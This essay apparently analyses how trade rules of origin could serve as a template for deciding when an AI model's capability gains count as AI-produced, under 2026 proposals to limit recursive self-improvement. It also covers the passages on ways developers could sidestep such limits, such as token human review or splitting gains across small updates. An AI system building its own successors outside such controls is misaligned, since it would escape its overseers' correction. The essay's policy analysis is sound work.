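# Trade rules of origin as a template for attributing AI contributions to models

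## What rules of origin decide, and why limits on AI self-improvement raise the same question

A rule of origin is a legal test that assigns a product to one country when its inputs or processing come from several, as they often do today. Customs officers need such rules because many trade measures depend on where goods come from. A farmer in one country may grow the cotton for a shirt, a mill in a second may spin and weave it, and a factory in a third may cut and sew it, but the customs form has only one box for the country of origin.

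Lawmakers who want to restrict AI self-improvement face a similar problem. Several proposals from 2026 would treat the development of an AI model differently if AI systems, rather than people, did the work. At the leading companies, people and AI systems now do that work together, so someone has to decide when the result counts as the AI's. The comparison with trade law is analysis. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use rules of origin this way, and no legislature or agency has endorsed the idea.

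### Why a product needs an origin

Tariffs are the most familiar reason for determining where a product comes from. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must in general charge each other the same tariff on a given product, with large exceptions. Countries charge less on goods from partners in a trade agreement, and many charge less on goods from poorer countries. They also impose extra duties on goods from named countries. Anti-dumping duties apply to goods that a foreign producer sells abroad for less than it charges at home, and countervailing duties offset a foreign government's subsidies.

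Suppose a shipment of shirts is worth $100,000 and the ordinary tariff is 16 percent, so the importer owes $16,000. If identical shirts come from a trade-agreement partner, the importer may owe nothing. If they come from a country whose shirts face an additional 25 percent duty, the importer owes $41,000.

Quotas also depend on origin, because they limit how much of a product may enter from a particular country. Customs has to know which country's allowance a shipment uses up. The United States, Canada and the European Union kept quotas on clothing until the end of 2004, so manufacturers had good reason to arrange production so that their goods counted as products of a country with unused allowance.

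Governments also consider origin when they buy things. Under the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, US federal agencies making larger purchases may generally buy only products of the United States or approved countries. Sanctions can ban a country's goods altogether. Ordinary origin is sometimes too easy to change for this purpose, so the United States bars diamonds mined in Russia even if they are cut and polished in another country, which would normally give them a new origin. Origin also determines what a "Made in" label must show and which country a shipment is counted under in trade statistics.

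Origin has no consequence by itself. A legislature or treaty first decides what should happen to goods from a certain place, and the rule of origin then determines which goods the measure covers. A drafter who confuses these two jobs can write a careful test without a clear idea of its purpose, and the right strictness depends heavily on that purpose. The Russian diamond ban is strict about origin because it is meant to cut off revenue from mining, while a labelling rule for the same stones could reasonably be looser.

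### Preferential and non-preferential rules

Preferential rules of origin determine which goods get a lower tariff under a trade agreement or a scheme for developing countries. Without them, a producer outside the agreement could send its goods through a member country and get the lower rate without doing any real work there. Negotiators therefore require that enough of the production take place inside the agreement's territory, often with a separate requirement for each product. A trader who claims the lower rate must be able to support the claim. If the claim fails, the ordinary tariff applies.

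Non-preferential rules assign origin for everything else, including anti-dumping duties, quotas, labels, procurement and statistics. The WTO's Agreement on Rules of Origin, which took effect in 1995, lists these uses and, among other restrictions, bars members from using the rules to pursue trade objectives. The agreement also started a programme to write one common set of non-preferential rules for all members within three years, but the members never finished it. Two importing countries can therefore assign the same shirt to different countries of origin, and each can be correct under its own law.

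Under a preferential rule, customs can reject a claim without working out where the goods come from. A non-preferential rule has to assign a country to every product, so it usually needs a fallback for goods that fail the main test. A ban on AI-produced improvements is closer to the non-preferential case, because a developer needs a definite answer on whether the ban covers a project before starting work on it.

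A trader claiming a preferential tariff wants the goods to pass the origin test and will keep records to show that they do, whereas a trader facing anti-dumping duties wants the goods to count as coming from somewhere else. A developer under a ban on AI self-improvement is like the second trader, because it has an incentive to describe its work as human. If a law instead offered lighter obligations to developers who could show that people did the work, a regulator could refuse the claim for lack of evidence. Both laws could use the same dividing line between human and AI work, but the burden of proof would probably matter as much as the line.

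### Goods from one country and goods from several

Customs law sorts products into two basic cases. The first is goods produced entirely in one country, which are "wholly obtained" there. Examples are minerals from its mines, crops from its fields, animals born and raised on its farms, and goods made there only from such materials. Their origin is rarely hard to determine, though lawyers have had to settle some odd points. Fish caught on the high seas, for example, usually take the origin of the country whose flag the ship flies.

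When a good is made in several countries, customs needs a test to assign it one country of origin. Customs may ask whether processing turned the inputs into a new article with a different name, character or use (substantial transformation), whether the finished good falls in a different customs category from its foreign inputs (a tariff shift), or what percentage of the good's value comes from a given source (a value share). Export-control law adds two more tests. Under a de minimis threshold, regulators ignore controlled content below a set percentage, and under a direct product rule they regulate a foreign-made item if someone used controlled technology or equipment to make it. All five are candidates for an origin test for models, meaning a rule that decides whether a model, or an improvement in one, counts as AI-produced.

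### How developers build a model, and where AI helps

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Companies organise the work differently, but the main stages are similar.

- **Data.** The developer collects text, code, images and other material, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind to use. AI systems can filter this material, and they can also write new training examples, which developers call synthetic data.
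- **Experiments.** Researchers train many small models to find out which changes are worth making at full scale. They might compare two mixtures of data or two designs for the network. An AI system can propose a change, set up the comparison, watch it run and write up the result.
- **Code.** Engineers write the software that moves data, coordinates thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. AI systems write a good deal of code of this kind.
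- **The training run.** The developer feeds the data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This stage takes most of the computing power in a large pretraining project. It is largely automatic and always has been, although people and AI tools monitor it and fix faults.
- **Post-training.** The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with rewards for success. People once supplied most of the judgments here. AI systems can now write tasks and grade answers.

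Stages overlap, and a developer may return to earlier ones several times. A failed experiment leaves no trace in the weights, though it may have saved the developer from a costly mistake. Choosing what to build next and testing the finished model both continue throughout the process.

The largest companies increasingly use their own AI systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives more detailed evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's Claude models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8),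 and METR thought that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reported that people still controlled the process and that much of the gain came from researchers using models as assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Still, the rough picture is enough to place today's leading models in the customs scheme, where they resemble a shirt made in several countries. A model built with no AI help would be the equivalent of a wholly obtained good, and few if any leading models now fit that description. At the other extreme, a model built by an AI system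 with no human involvement does not exist yet. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on November 30, 2026 that models could not yet build their successors on their own but could become able to in the near future.

### Proposals that need a dividing line

Most of the proposals concern recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Published definitions differ on whether RSI must happen without human involvement. The Indian Express defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. The Straits Times defines it as AI systems using their own improvements to refine performance and build more capable versions, with no condition about people. Nobody is doing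 RSI under the first definition, but Anthropic's present practice arguably qualifies under the second.

The Human Control Over AI Act is a planned bill that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, summarised for CNBC in late September 2026. It would ban models that recursively self-improve or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, published by The Next Web. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. A new agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab. Employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

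The Next Web had not seen the bill, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public text, definition of self-improvement or record of introduction. The reported wording can be read two ways. If "on their own" also limits the words about self-improvement, a company might escape the ban by having a person approve each step. If it does not, the ban could reach a company whose engineers merely use last year's model to write code for this year's. Stan was paraphrasing a summary, so the phrase may not match the bill, but a final text would have to settle the point. Khanna has since called for "a global pause on RSI" as one of his principles for a treaty with China. He explained the term there as self-improving AI, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, but that does not clarify where the boundary lies.

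Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bill's main prohibition does not depend on who built the system. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The prohibition is like a tariff set at one rate for every country, which customs can apply without determining where goods came from.

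One provision of the bill still raises the question. It would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. To apply it, a regulator would have to judge what a system could contribute to building another, even if it had contributed nothing so far. The bill would also pause work on advanced systems until a new federal department was staffed and had issued its rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, whether people or AI did the work. The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust each year. Both bills were still in committee when Tom's Guide described them in the autumn in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Casar renewed his call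 for the ban on November 30.

**Waiting periods.** Casar was responding to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Amodei distinguishes using AI as a development aid from full RSI, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. He proposes that a company wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

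Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the commitment in his post *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and considers it hopelessly short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects instead that rules aimed at full RSI would let companies get dangerously close to the line and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His objection matters for the choice of test, because if a law covers only development with no people in it, a company can avoid the law by keeping one researcher in the process.

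A waiting period avoids part of the difficulty, because nobody has to decide afterwards who deserves credit for the result. The company has to know only which model it is using and for what purpose. But the exemption for safety work requires someone to separate safety research from capabilities research, and research that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more capable. As worded, Anthropic's own rule also applies only to the new model, so the company can keep using the previous one, which may have been the best in the world two weeks earlier.

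Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Rep. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Without banning anything, it would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop later models by themselves. Whitesides's office says federal evaluators could ask companies for their figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completed without human review and how they made those estimates. "Without human review" is more concrete than "self-improvement", and companies could probably count it. But human review is easy to claim on paper, because a person can approve a thousand changes without reading them.

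The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy nonprofit that works on emerging security threats, published Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* as the first article in a series from its RSI initiative. Jackson asks where ordinary AI development ends and recursive self-improvement begins, and which setups need stricter protections. The second question is useful because it allows different arrangements of people and AI to carry different duties, whereas a ban tends to force a yes or no.

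In a June 2026 review of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that it relied on definitions and measurements that did not exist, including metrics for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The institute was particularly worried that Congress could displace state AI laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to build. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page describes broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

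### When a gain counts as AI-produced

Limits on AI self-improvement raise the question of when a capability gain counts as AI-produced if developers achieved it with some AI assistance. A capability gain here is a model's improvement over a stated predecessor on a stated measure, and AI assistance is work by AI systems on the code, data, experiments or research ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, draws much the same question from the METR findings, asking what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Anthropic's safety policy contains one partial answer, a threshold that applies when progress doubles in speed and the change is plausibly attributable to AI, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

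Estimates of AI's contribution to a model can differ widely depending on the measure, as an invented example shows. A new model scores 70 on a test where its predecessor scored 60. AI systems wrote 80 percent of the new code and ran most of the experiments. Two researchers picked the three experimental results that went into the final training run. One of those results came from the researchers' own idea and accounts for 6 of the 10 points gained. Without AI, the team would have needed another year to reach the same score.

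Counting lines of code attributes the gain to AI, while looking at who made the last important decision attributes it to humans. Tracing the gain back to ideas credits the researchers with most of it. Asking what would have happened without AI gives yet another answer, because there would have been no new model at the date of release. Each method has a rough counterpart in trade or export-control law, where officials and courts have had decades to find out how companies respond to it. The comparison is imperfect because countries exist before the shirt does and remain separate from it, while the AI that helps build a model may be that model's predecessor, itself the product of people and earlier AI systems.

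## Deciding what receives an origin and which inputs count

Customs officers assign an origin to a physical thing, such as a shirt or a car, so it is usually clear what the origin belongs to. This is less obvious for a model. For the invented model that scored 70 on a test where its predecessor scored 60, a law could assign an origin to the weights, the product that customers use, or the ten-point gain, and these origins can differ within the same project. The choice also limits which kinds of AI assistance a regulator can count, because customs law treats an input that ends up in the product very differently from a tool that stays in the factory.

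### What the origin belongs to

Trade lawyers call the thing that receives an origin the unit of qualification. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2023) contains a revised text of the pan-Euro-Mediterranean convention, a common set of preferential rules for the EU and its neighbours. Under that text, the unit is whatever the Harmonised System, the international catalogue of goods, treats as one product. An assembly of parts classified under a single heading gets one origin, while each pump in a consignment of identical pumps has to qualify. Ordinary tools and spare parts that come with a machine count as part of the machine.

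There is no equivalent catalogue of AI models, so a statute would have to define the unit itself.

The weights are the easiest to identify, because they are stored in a file, and a regulator can compute a short fingerprint of it and check later whether anyone has changed the file. But a training run saves many versions, and any further training produces another, so the law would have to define when a set of weights counts as finished. An origin for the weights also covers everything that has shaped them since the first training run, including text that people wrote long before AI systems could help, so AI's part in the latest improvement could look tiny by comparison.

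A released product usually includes more than weights. A chatbot may combine several models with search tools, content filters and standing instructions. Trade law can handle such bundles. Under the pan-Euro-Mediterranean text, a set of goods still qualifies if its non-qualifying items make up no more than 15 percent of its price. The bigger problem with using released products as the unit is that companies use new models internally before they sell them. A company that used a model to build its successor but never released that model would never face the test. Anthropic's 14-day commitment avoids this gap because it runs from the end of training.

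The capability gain comes closest to what the proposed limits are meant to control. US customs law has a rough precedent for counting only what someone added. When a factory abroad assembles American-made components, the importer can deduct their value from the value subject to duty. In an example in the customs regulations on eCFR, the importer of a capacitor pays duty on its value less the cost of the American foil, paper, tape and film inside it. If the capacitor is worth a dollar and those components cost 40 cents, the importer pays duty on 60 cents.

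A model's gain is harder to define than a physical part such as a capacitor, because it depends on which predecessor and which measure are used. The developer has an interest in both choices. The gain looks small if the model is compared with last month's internal version, or on a test where the predecessor already scored 97 out of 100. A developer could also spread an improvement over many updates, each too small to count. A workable law would probably have to name the predecessor, for example the developer's most capable model a year earlier, and let someone other than the developer pick the tests.

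### A model fine-tuned from an older one

The choice of unit matters most with fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Suppose people built a model with almost no AI assistance, and it scores 60. Two years later, an AI system writes 50,000 worked solutions, the developer fine-tunes the old model on them, and the score rises to 70. The reverse case is an old model that AI systems largely built and that people fine-tune on examples they wrote themselves.

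| Unit | Human-built model, AI-made fine-tuning | AI-built model, human-made fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole history | Mostly human | Mostly AI |
| Weights, last stage only | AI | Human |
| Released product | No answer until release, then as for weights, plus any added software | The same |
| Capability gain | AI | Human |

The two rows for weights give opposite answers, so a drafter who chooses weights still has to decide how far back to look. Customs law has faced the same problem with used goods. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), a part recovered in North America from a used machine counts as North American once it goes into a remanufactured machine. The implementing statute, in govinfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, requires that the used machine be taken apart and the part restored to working condition. Apparently the part could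 have been cast in Japan originally. A similar rule for models would disregard where the old weights came from, which would help a developer pass off an AI-built model as human work after a light fine-tune. The statute also requires a remanufactured good to perform about as well as a new one, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model to improve on its original performance.

The capacitor deduction is also hard to apply to models. The regulations allow it for assembly but not for weaving American thread into cloth abroad, because weaving does more than put components together. Ordinary fine-tuning is more like weaving, since it can change every weight in the old model. Some developers instead leave the old weights unchanged and train a small separate file of adjustments, which is closer to assembly. The two methods can produce similar gains, so an origin test that treated them differently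 would push developers towards whichever one the law favoured.

The pan-Euro-Mediterranean text also lists operations that are too slight to confer origin even if the product would otherwise qualify. They include simple painting, sharpening, sifting, bottling and attaching labels. A list for models could include renaming a model, compressing its weights so that it runs on cheaper chips, and rewriting its standing instructions. The list should not cover all fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can be trivial but can also account for most of what makes a model useful.

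For a law aimed at AI self-improvement, the gain between model versions seems the best unit to assign an origin to, with the weights used to identify which models the regulator is comparing. The developer should also have to keep a record of the origin of each earlier gain. Otherwise, the regulator could see a human-made gain of two points in one version and miss an AI-made gain of thirty in the version before it.

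### Materials and tools

Trade agreements then classify the inputs to a product. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, which uses the Canadian name for the USMCA, defines a material as a good that a producer uses to make another good, including a part or an ingredient. An indirect material is one that the producer uses to make, test or inspect the good, or to run the factory, but doesn't physically incorporate into the good. The US statute lists fuel and energy, tools, dies and moulds, spare parts for machinery, lubricants, workers' gloves and glasses, testing equipment, and catalysts and solvents. It also covers anything else that isn't incorporated into the product, if the producer can reasonably show that its use was part of production.

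Article 4.9 of the agreement treats all indirect materials as originating, so these materials qualify as North American wherever they were made. A car plant in Mexico can stamp doors with a German press and Japanese dies without weakening the car's claim to a lower tariff.

EU rules reach a similar result in a different way. Under the pan-Euro-Mediterranean text, customs disregards the origin of "neutral elements", which are energy and fuel, plant and equipment, machines and tools, and other goods that neither enter the product's final composition nor were meant to. The EU's general customs rules use the same list for its tariff scheme for developing countries, in *Article 52 Neutral elements*. Under a parallel provision, *Article 67 Neutral elements*, nobody needs to determine the origin of these goods.

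Rules of origin probably ignore tools because tracing them would be impractical. A press may stamp parts for a hundred products over 20 years, and its own parts came from somewhere too. Negotiators also mostly care about where the work on the product happens, and a local factory with a foreign press still employs local people. In export control, by contrast, the direct product rule does count tools.

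The difference between "originating" and "no account" could matter more for models than for cars. Suppose AI tools did 40 percent of the work on a model, AI-made materials accounted for 30 percent, and people did the rest. Counting the tools as human, by analogy with the USMCA, gives AI a 30 percent share. Leaving the tools out of the total gives AI 50 percent.

### Sorting AI assistance

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Only a little of this work resembles a material.

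The clearest material is an older model's weights, when a developer starts from them. AI-written training data comes next, along with distilled outputs, which are answers a developer collects from one model to train another. Data shapes the weights directly, and models sometimes reproduce passages of it. But a strict reading of the USMCA definition could exclude even this data. Nobody can take a training example out of the finished file, so it is arguably more like a mould, which shapes the plastic but does not become part of it. The EU wording about final composition leaves the same doubt. A drafter who wants AI-written data to count should name it and not rely on the word "incorporated".

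Grading is a borderline case. In post-training, an AI system may score a model's answers, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Another AI system may score the finished model to see whether it is ready for release. This second use resembles inspection, and the US statute treats inspection equipment as an indirect material. Using scores to change the weights goes beyond inspection, and it seems right to count those scores with training data. Filtering is also hard to classify. If an AI system selects the best tenth of a large collection of human writing, the material is still human and the filter is a tool, but the selection may account for much of the improvement.

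Code is mostly a tool, since none of the training software remains in the weights. AI-run experiments resemble test equipment. Ideas fit the scheme worst, because both kinds of material in the USMCA are goods and an idea is not a good. The closest equivalent to an idea in customs rules is design work.

| AI assistance | Nearest class in customs law | Would a literal transplant count it? |
|---|---|---|
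| Older AI-built weights as a starting point | Material | Yes |
| AI-written training data, distilled outputs | Material, with some doubt | Probably |
| AI scores that adjust the weights | Between material and test equipment | Unclear |
| AI-written training code | Tool | No |
| AI-run experiments | Tool or test equipment | No |
| AI-proposed research ideas | Design work | No |

Copying the trade rules literally would therefore leave out much of the help AI gives to research. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of new code at Google, and none of the code used only in training would count. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. That help wouldn't count either. An AI system could choose every idea, write every line of code and run every experiment, and the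 model would still count as human-made if it learned only from human writing. But a model that people designed by hand would count as partly AI-made if they trained it on AI-written maths problems. Developers could then avoid the law by automating their research and using less synthetic data, which is nearly the opposite of what the proposals intend.

How an input is classified also depends on what receives the origin. If the product receives it, AI-written software that ships with a chatbot is a material, because customers get it as a component. If the weights receive it, the same software does not count. A capability gain has no components, so the customs distinction between materials and tools cannot be applied to it. A drafter who assigns origin to the gain therefore has to list the kinds of AI assistance that count.

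### Counting design work as an assist

Customs law does count tools and designs when it values an imported good. Duty is usually a percentage of the price, so a buyer could reduce it by giving the foreign factory free moulds and drawings so that the factory charged less. To prevent this, section 1401a of govinfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties* adds to the price "the value, apportioned as appropriate, of any assist".

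eCFR's *§ 152.102 Definitions* defines assists as things that the buyer supplies free or at a reduced cost. They can be components, tools, moulds or goods that the factory uses up. Engineering, development, artwork, design work, plans and sketches also count if the work was done outside the United States and was necessary for production.

Suppose a US retailer pays a Vietnamese factory $2 million for shoes and supplies it with free moulds worth $100,000 and drawings that a studio in Milan made for $50,000. Customs applies the duty to $2.15 million. If a New York studio had made the drawings, the figure would be $2.1 million. The shoes are products of Vietnam either way. An assist, such as the moulds, changes the value that customs taxes but not the country of origin, so an origin test that counted assists would be using them for a new purpose.

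It still looks like a better starting point than the rules on indirect materials, because customs officials have had to decide which services count. In *Assists; Services; Fringe Benefits*, a US customs ruling republished by TariffLens, officials found that the work of technical designers and their manager was an assist, but that the work of a quality-control coordinator and secondary testing were not. The importer could divide the cost of the designers among products according to how much of their work went to each. By analogy, AI work on the design of a training run would count, but AI checks on the finished model would not. A developer could divide up AI research effort by logging which projects its systems worked on.

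The condition that design work be necessary for production is open to dispute. TariffLens' *Request for Internal Advice* describes a dispute over a foreign parent company's shoe designs, which included the claim that the designs only specified what to make and so were not necessary to make it. An AI developer could similarly argue that its AI system only suggested what to try and that the engineers did the building. An origin test should not accept this argument, because deciding what to try can be the most valuable part of research. In the invented example, one idea accounted for 6 of the 10 points gained. The law should cover proposals that a developer adopted, whoever carried them out.

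Some of the valuation rules would also transfer badly. Customs values a public-domain design at the cost of obtaining copies. Under this rule, an AI-discovered training method that another company had published would be assigned almost no value, even if it produced most of a gain. The rule for designs that people in several countries worked on is more useful, since customs counts only the value added outside the United States. A regulator could likewise count only what AI systems added to an idea that began with a person, though somebody would have to estimate that contribution.

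At least one origin test already gives credit for research. To get a lower tariff on a car under the USMCA, the producer must show that a share of the car's cost involves high-wage work. According to the US Department of Labor, the required share for passenger vehicles has been 40 percent since July 2023. Up to 10 percentage points of that can come from spending on research and information technology. This credit equals the producer's annual North American wages for research, design, engineering, testing and software as a percentage of its annual North American wages for production. A company that pays $80 million in research and technology wages and $1 billion in production wages gets 8 points.

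The calculation uses company-wide wages, so nobody has to show which engineer contributed to which car. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's spending on AI research agents with its spending on human researchers. The ratio would be easy to audit, but it would give little idea of who produced a particular gain. The regulator would also have to drop the 10-point cap, because the car rule mainly rewards high-wage manufacturing, while a test for models would mainly concern research.

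On balance, a drafter should treat AI-written code, AI-run experiments and AI-proposed ideas roughly as assists, but drop the condition that a buyer supplied them free, because developers normally use their own AI systems. A short list of neutral inputs could still cover AI that manages cooling in a data centre or schedules meetings. Almost everything else that AI does in research can affect the result.

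### The design file in 3D printing

Trade lawyers have debated a similar question about 3D printing. An engineer in one country may design a part as a digital file, a chemical company in another may make the powder, and a shop in a third may print the part. Most of the skill and perhaps most of the value are in the file, but the usual origin tests focus on the powder and the printing.

Wade's doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, *Regulation of Trade in 3D Printed Goods and WTO Modernization* (2022), examines whether the file used to print an object should count towards the object's origin. She argues that current rules assume manufacturing by human labour and may cause traders trouble when machines replace much of that labour. Goods and services have separate rules of origin, and it is unclear whether a file is a good, a service or both. The file is also hard to value because it can print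 one part or a million. Wade considers tying the printed object's origin to the file's origin and proposes a WTO instrument on preferential rules for advanced manufactured goods. Her proposal would be new law, so a drafter could draw on her reasoning but not on experience of applying the rule.

The parallel with models is fairly close. The training recipe, meaning the code and the choices behind it, corresponds to the file, the data to the powder, and the chips to the printer. If an AI system wrote the recipe, ignoring the recipe would be as odd as ignoring the file. But a 3D file largely fixes the shape of the object before printing starts, whereas a developer often has to run a training recipe to find out what it will produce, so it is harder to credit the recipe with a known share of the result. The recipe is also scattered across code, settings and discussions between people and AI systems,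 while a print shop receives a file that it can keep and show to customs.

The incentives also differ. An exporter in a country with many designers would be glad for the file to count, but an AI developer facing a ban would want the recipe left out. The developer would also hold nearly all the records showing who wrote the recipe.

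## Testing for a new and different product: substantial transformation

When a product is made in several countries, US customs officials usually assign its origin to the last country where it was substantially transformed, meaning it became a new article with a different name, character or use. They use this test for "Made in" labels, for the special tariffs on Chinese goods and for federal purchasing. A similar test for models would credit a model to whoever was responsible for the last step that produced something new. Courts have disagreed for more than a century about what counts as new, and a statute that applied their test to models would lead to the same disputes.

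### Corks, shoes and hand tools

The wording of the substantial transformation test comes from *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Ass'n v. United States* (1908), a U.S. Supreme Court case about corks. Anheuser-Busch imported corks from Spain, treated them in the United States and used them to bottle beer for export. It then sued for $27,000 in drawbacks, which are refunds of the duty on imported materials that a manufacturer uses in goods it exports. The company was entitled to the refund only if treating the corks counted as manufacturing them. The Court held that cleaning and coating a cork does not make a new article, because a new article must have "a distinctive name, character, or use".

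In Gibson-Thomsen (1940), a customs appeals court applied the idea of substantial transformation to origin labels. The U.S. Court of International Trade quotes the rule in *Cyber Power Systems (USA) Inc. v. United States* (2023). An imported article does not need an origin mark for retail buyers if an American manufacturer uses it as material for a new article with a new name, character and use, and the import becomes an integral part of that article. By that reasoning, an American company that turns imported steel into kettles does not have to tell kettle buyers where the steel came from.

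The 1908 opinion joined the criteria of name, character and use with "or", and the 1940 opinion joined them with "and". Courts now say that a change in any one is enough in principle, but they consider all three and treat a new name as the weakest evidence.

Later cases mostly concern work that is close to mere finishing. In Uniroyal (1982), the company made shoe uppers in Indonesia and sold them to Stride-Rite, which attached the soles in the United States. The judge held that the upper was already the essence of the shoe. Attaching a sole changed neither its shape nor its intended use, and was minor work compared with making the upper. In National Hand Tool (1992), the court ruled against an importer that brought in parts for socket wrenches and similar tools, then heat-treated, plated and assembled them. Heating changed the metal's microstructure but not its chemical composition. The parts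 also kept their form and names. For example, a piece called a "G-head" on arrival was still called a G-head in the finished tool.

Other processors have passed the test. Workers in Hong Kong cut embroidered Chinese cloth and sewed it into pillowcases, which an appeals court in Belcrest Linens (1984) found clearly different from cloth. In Ferrostaal (1987), a New Zealand plant coated Japanese steel sheet with zinc in a hot bath, and the hard, brittle sheet became a material that factories could shape. The coated and uncoated sheets could replace each other in perhaps one or two percent of uses.

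### A flashlight and a backup battery

Energizer wanted federal agencies to be able to buy its military flashlight as an American product. Nearly all of its roughly 50 components came from China, and workers in Vermont assembled, tested and boxed each flashlight in about seven minutes. In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of International Trade held that the flashlight was Chinese.

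Judge Mark Barnett considered whether assembly had changed the components' character, name or use. Their character did not change, because assembly did not alter the shape or material of any component. They also kept their names, since a switch lever inside a flashlight is still called a switch lever. Their use stayed the same because each one was already meant for this flashlight when it arrived, and the Chinese supplier had already cut the wires to length. Energizer argued that no component could work as a flashlight before assembly, but the judge thought that was the wrong comparison.

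Barnett also found the work too simple to make up for the lack of change. Nineteen of the components were screws, washers or nuts. Energizer pointed out that US production accounted for 45 percent of the flashlight's $23.55 cost, but Barnett gave little weight to a figure that reflected about seven minutes of labour. Customs officials had emphasised the LED, which produces the light, as the source of the flashlight's essential character. Barnett declined to apply that test, calling essential character "at best, a subsidiary consideration".

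Cyber Power Systems moved production of backup power supplies from China to the Philippines after the United States put an extra 25 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Customs decided that one shipment, covering five models of power supply and a surge protector, was still Chinese. In *Cyber Power Systems (USA) Inc. v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Court of International Trade refused to decide the case without a trial. The government had argued that components don't become a new article when a factory puts them to their predetermined use. Judge Leo Gordon answered that parts always have a predetermined use, so on that view nothing could ever be substantially transformed. The cloth in *Belcrest*, for example, was already intended for pillowcases. He also refused to focus on the main circuit board as the "essence" of the device, because the board has no battery and cannot supply emergency power.

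After the trial, Gordon found in 2023 that one of the six devices originated in the Philippines and the other five in China. Workers in the Philippines had built the Philippine device's main circuit board from 128 types of component and then assembled the rest of the device around it, turning parts that could not power anything into a working backup supply. Dated work orders for 1,440 boards supported the company's account.

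The other models had Chinese circuit boards, and Cyber Power's evidence about them consisted mostly of undated procedures and general descriptions of the factory. The company's documents also conflicted with its claims about where it had loaded the firmware, the built-in software that runs the device. Gordon held that Cyber Power had failed to prove its case, so he did not decide whether assembling a device around a Chinese board is a substantial transformation, which is what most importers wanted to know. Trade Law Daily (2023) reported that he later declined to reconsider.

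### Why importers cannot predict the result

Mojica, Farrell and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to what courts compare. Some courts look at the individual components, as in Energizer, and others at the finished item and how workers assembled it, as in Cyber Power. The choice can decide the case, because assembly can turn a box of parts into a flashlight even though each part, such as the switch lever, remains what it was.

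Courts have also considered how complex the work is, how much value it adds, whether it turns an industrial good into a consumer one, and whether it moves the product to a different customs category. They don't use these factors consistently, and no fixed number of parts or minutes separates simple assembly from manufacturing. The judge in National Hand Tool rejected the value-added factor because two importers could do identical work and get different origin rulings if they charged different prices.

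Gordon (2022) complained that without objective standards a court must "arbitrarily apply its own subjective standards". KPMG (2023) likewise described "seemingly arbitrarily and subjectively applied tests", and a trade lawyer told Law360 in *Top International Trade Rulings of 2023 So Far* (2023) that the correct analysis was unsettled. *In Search of Substantial Transformation* (O'Rourke, 2019), written for a conference of the trade court, surveys the cases.

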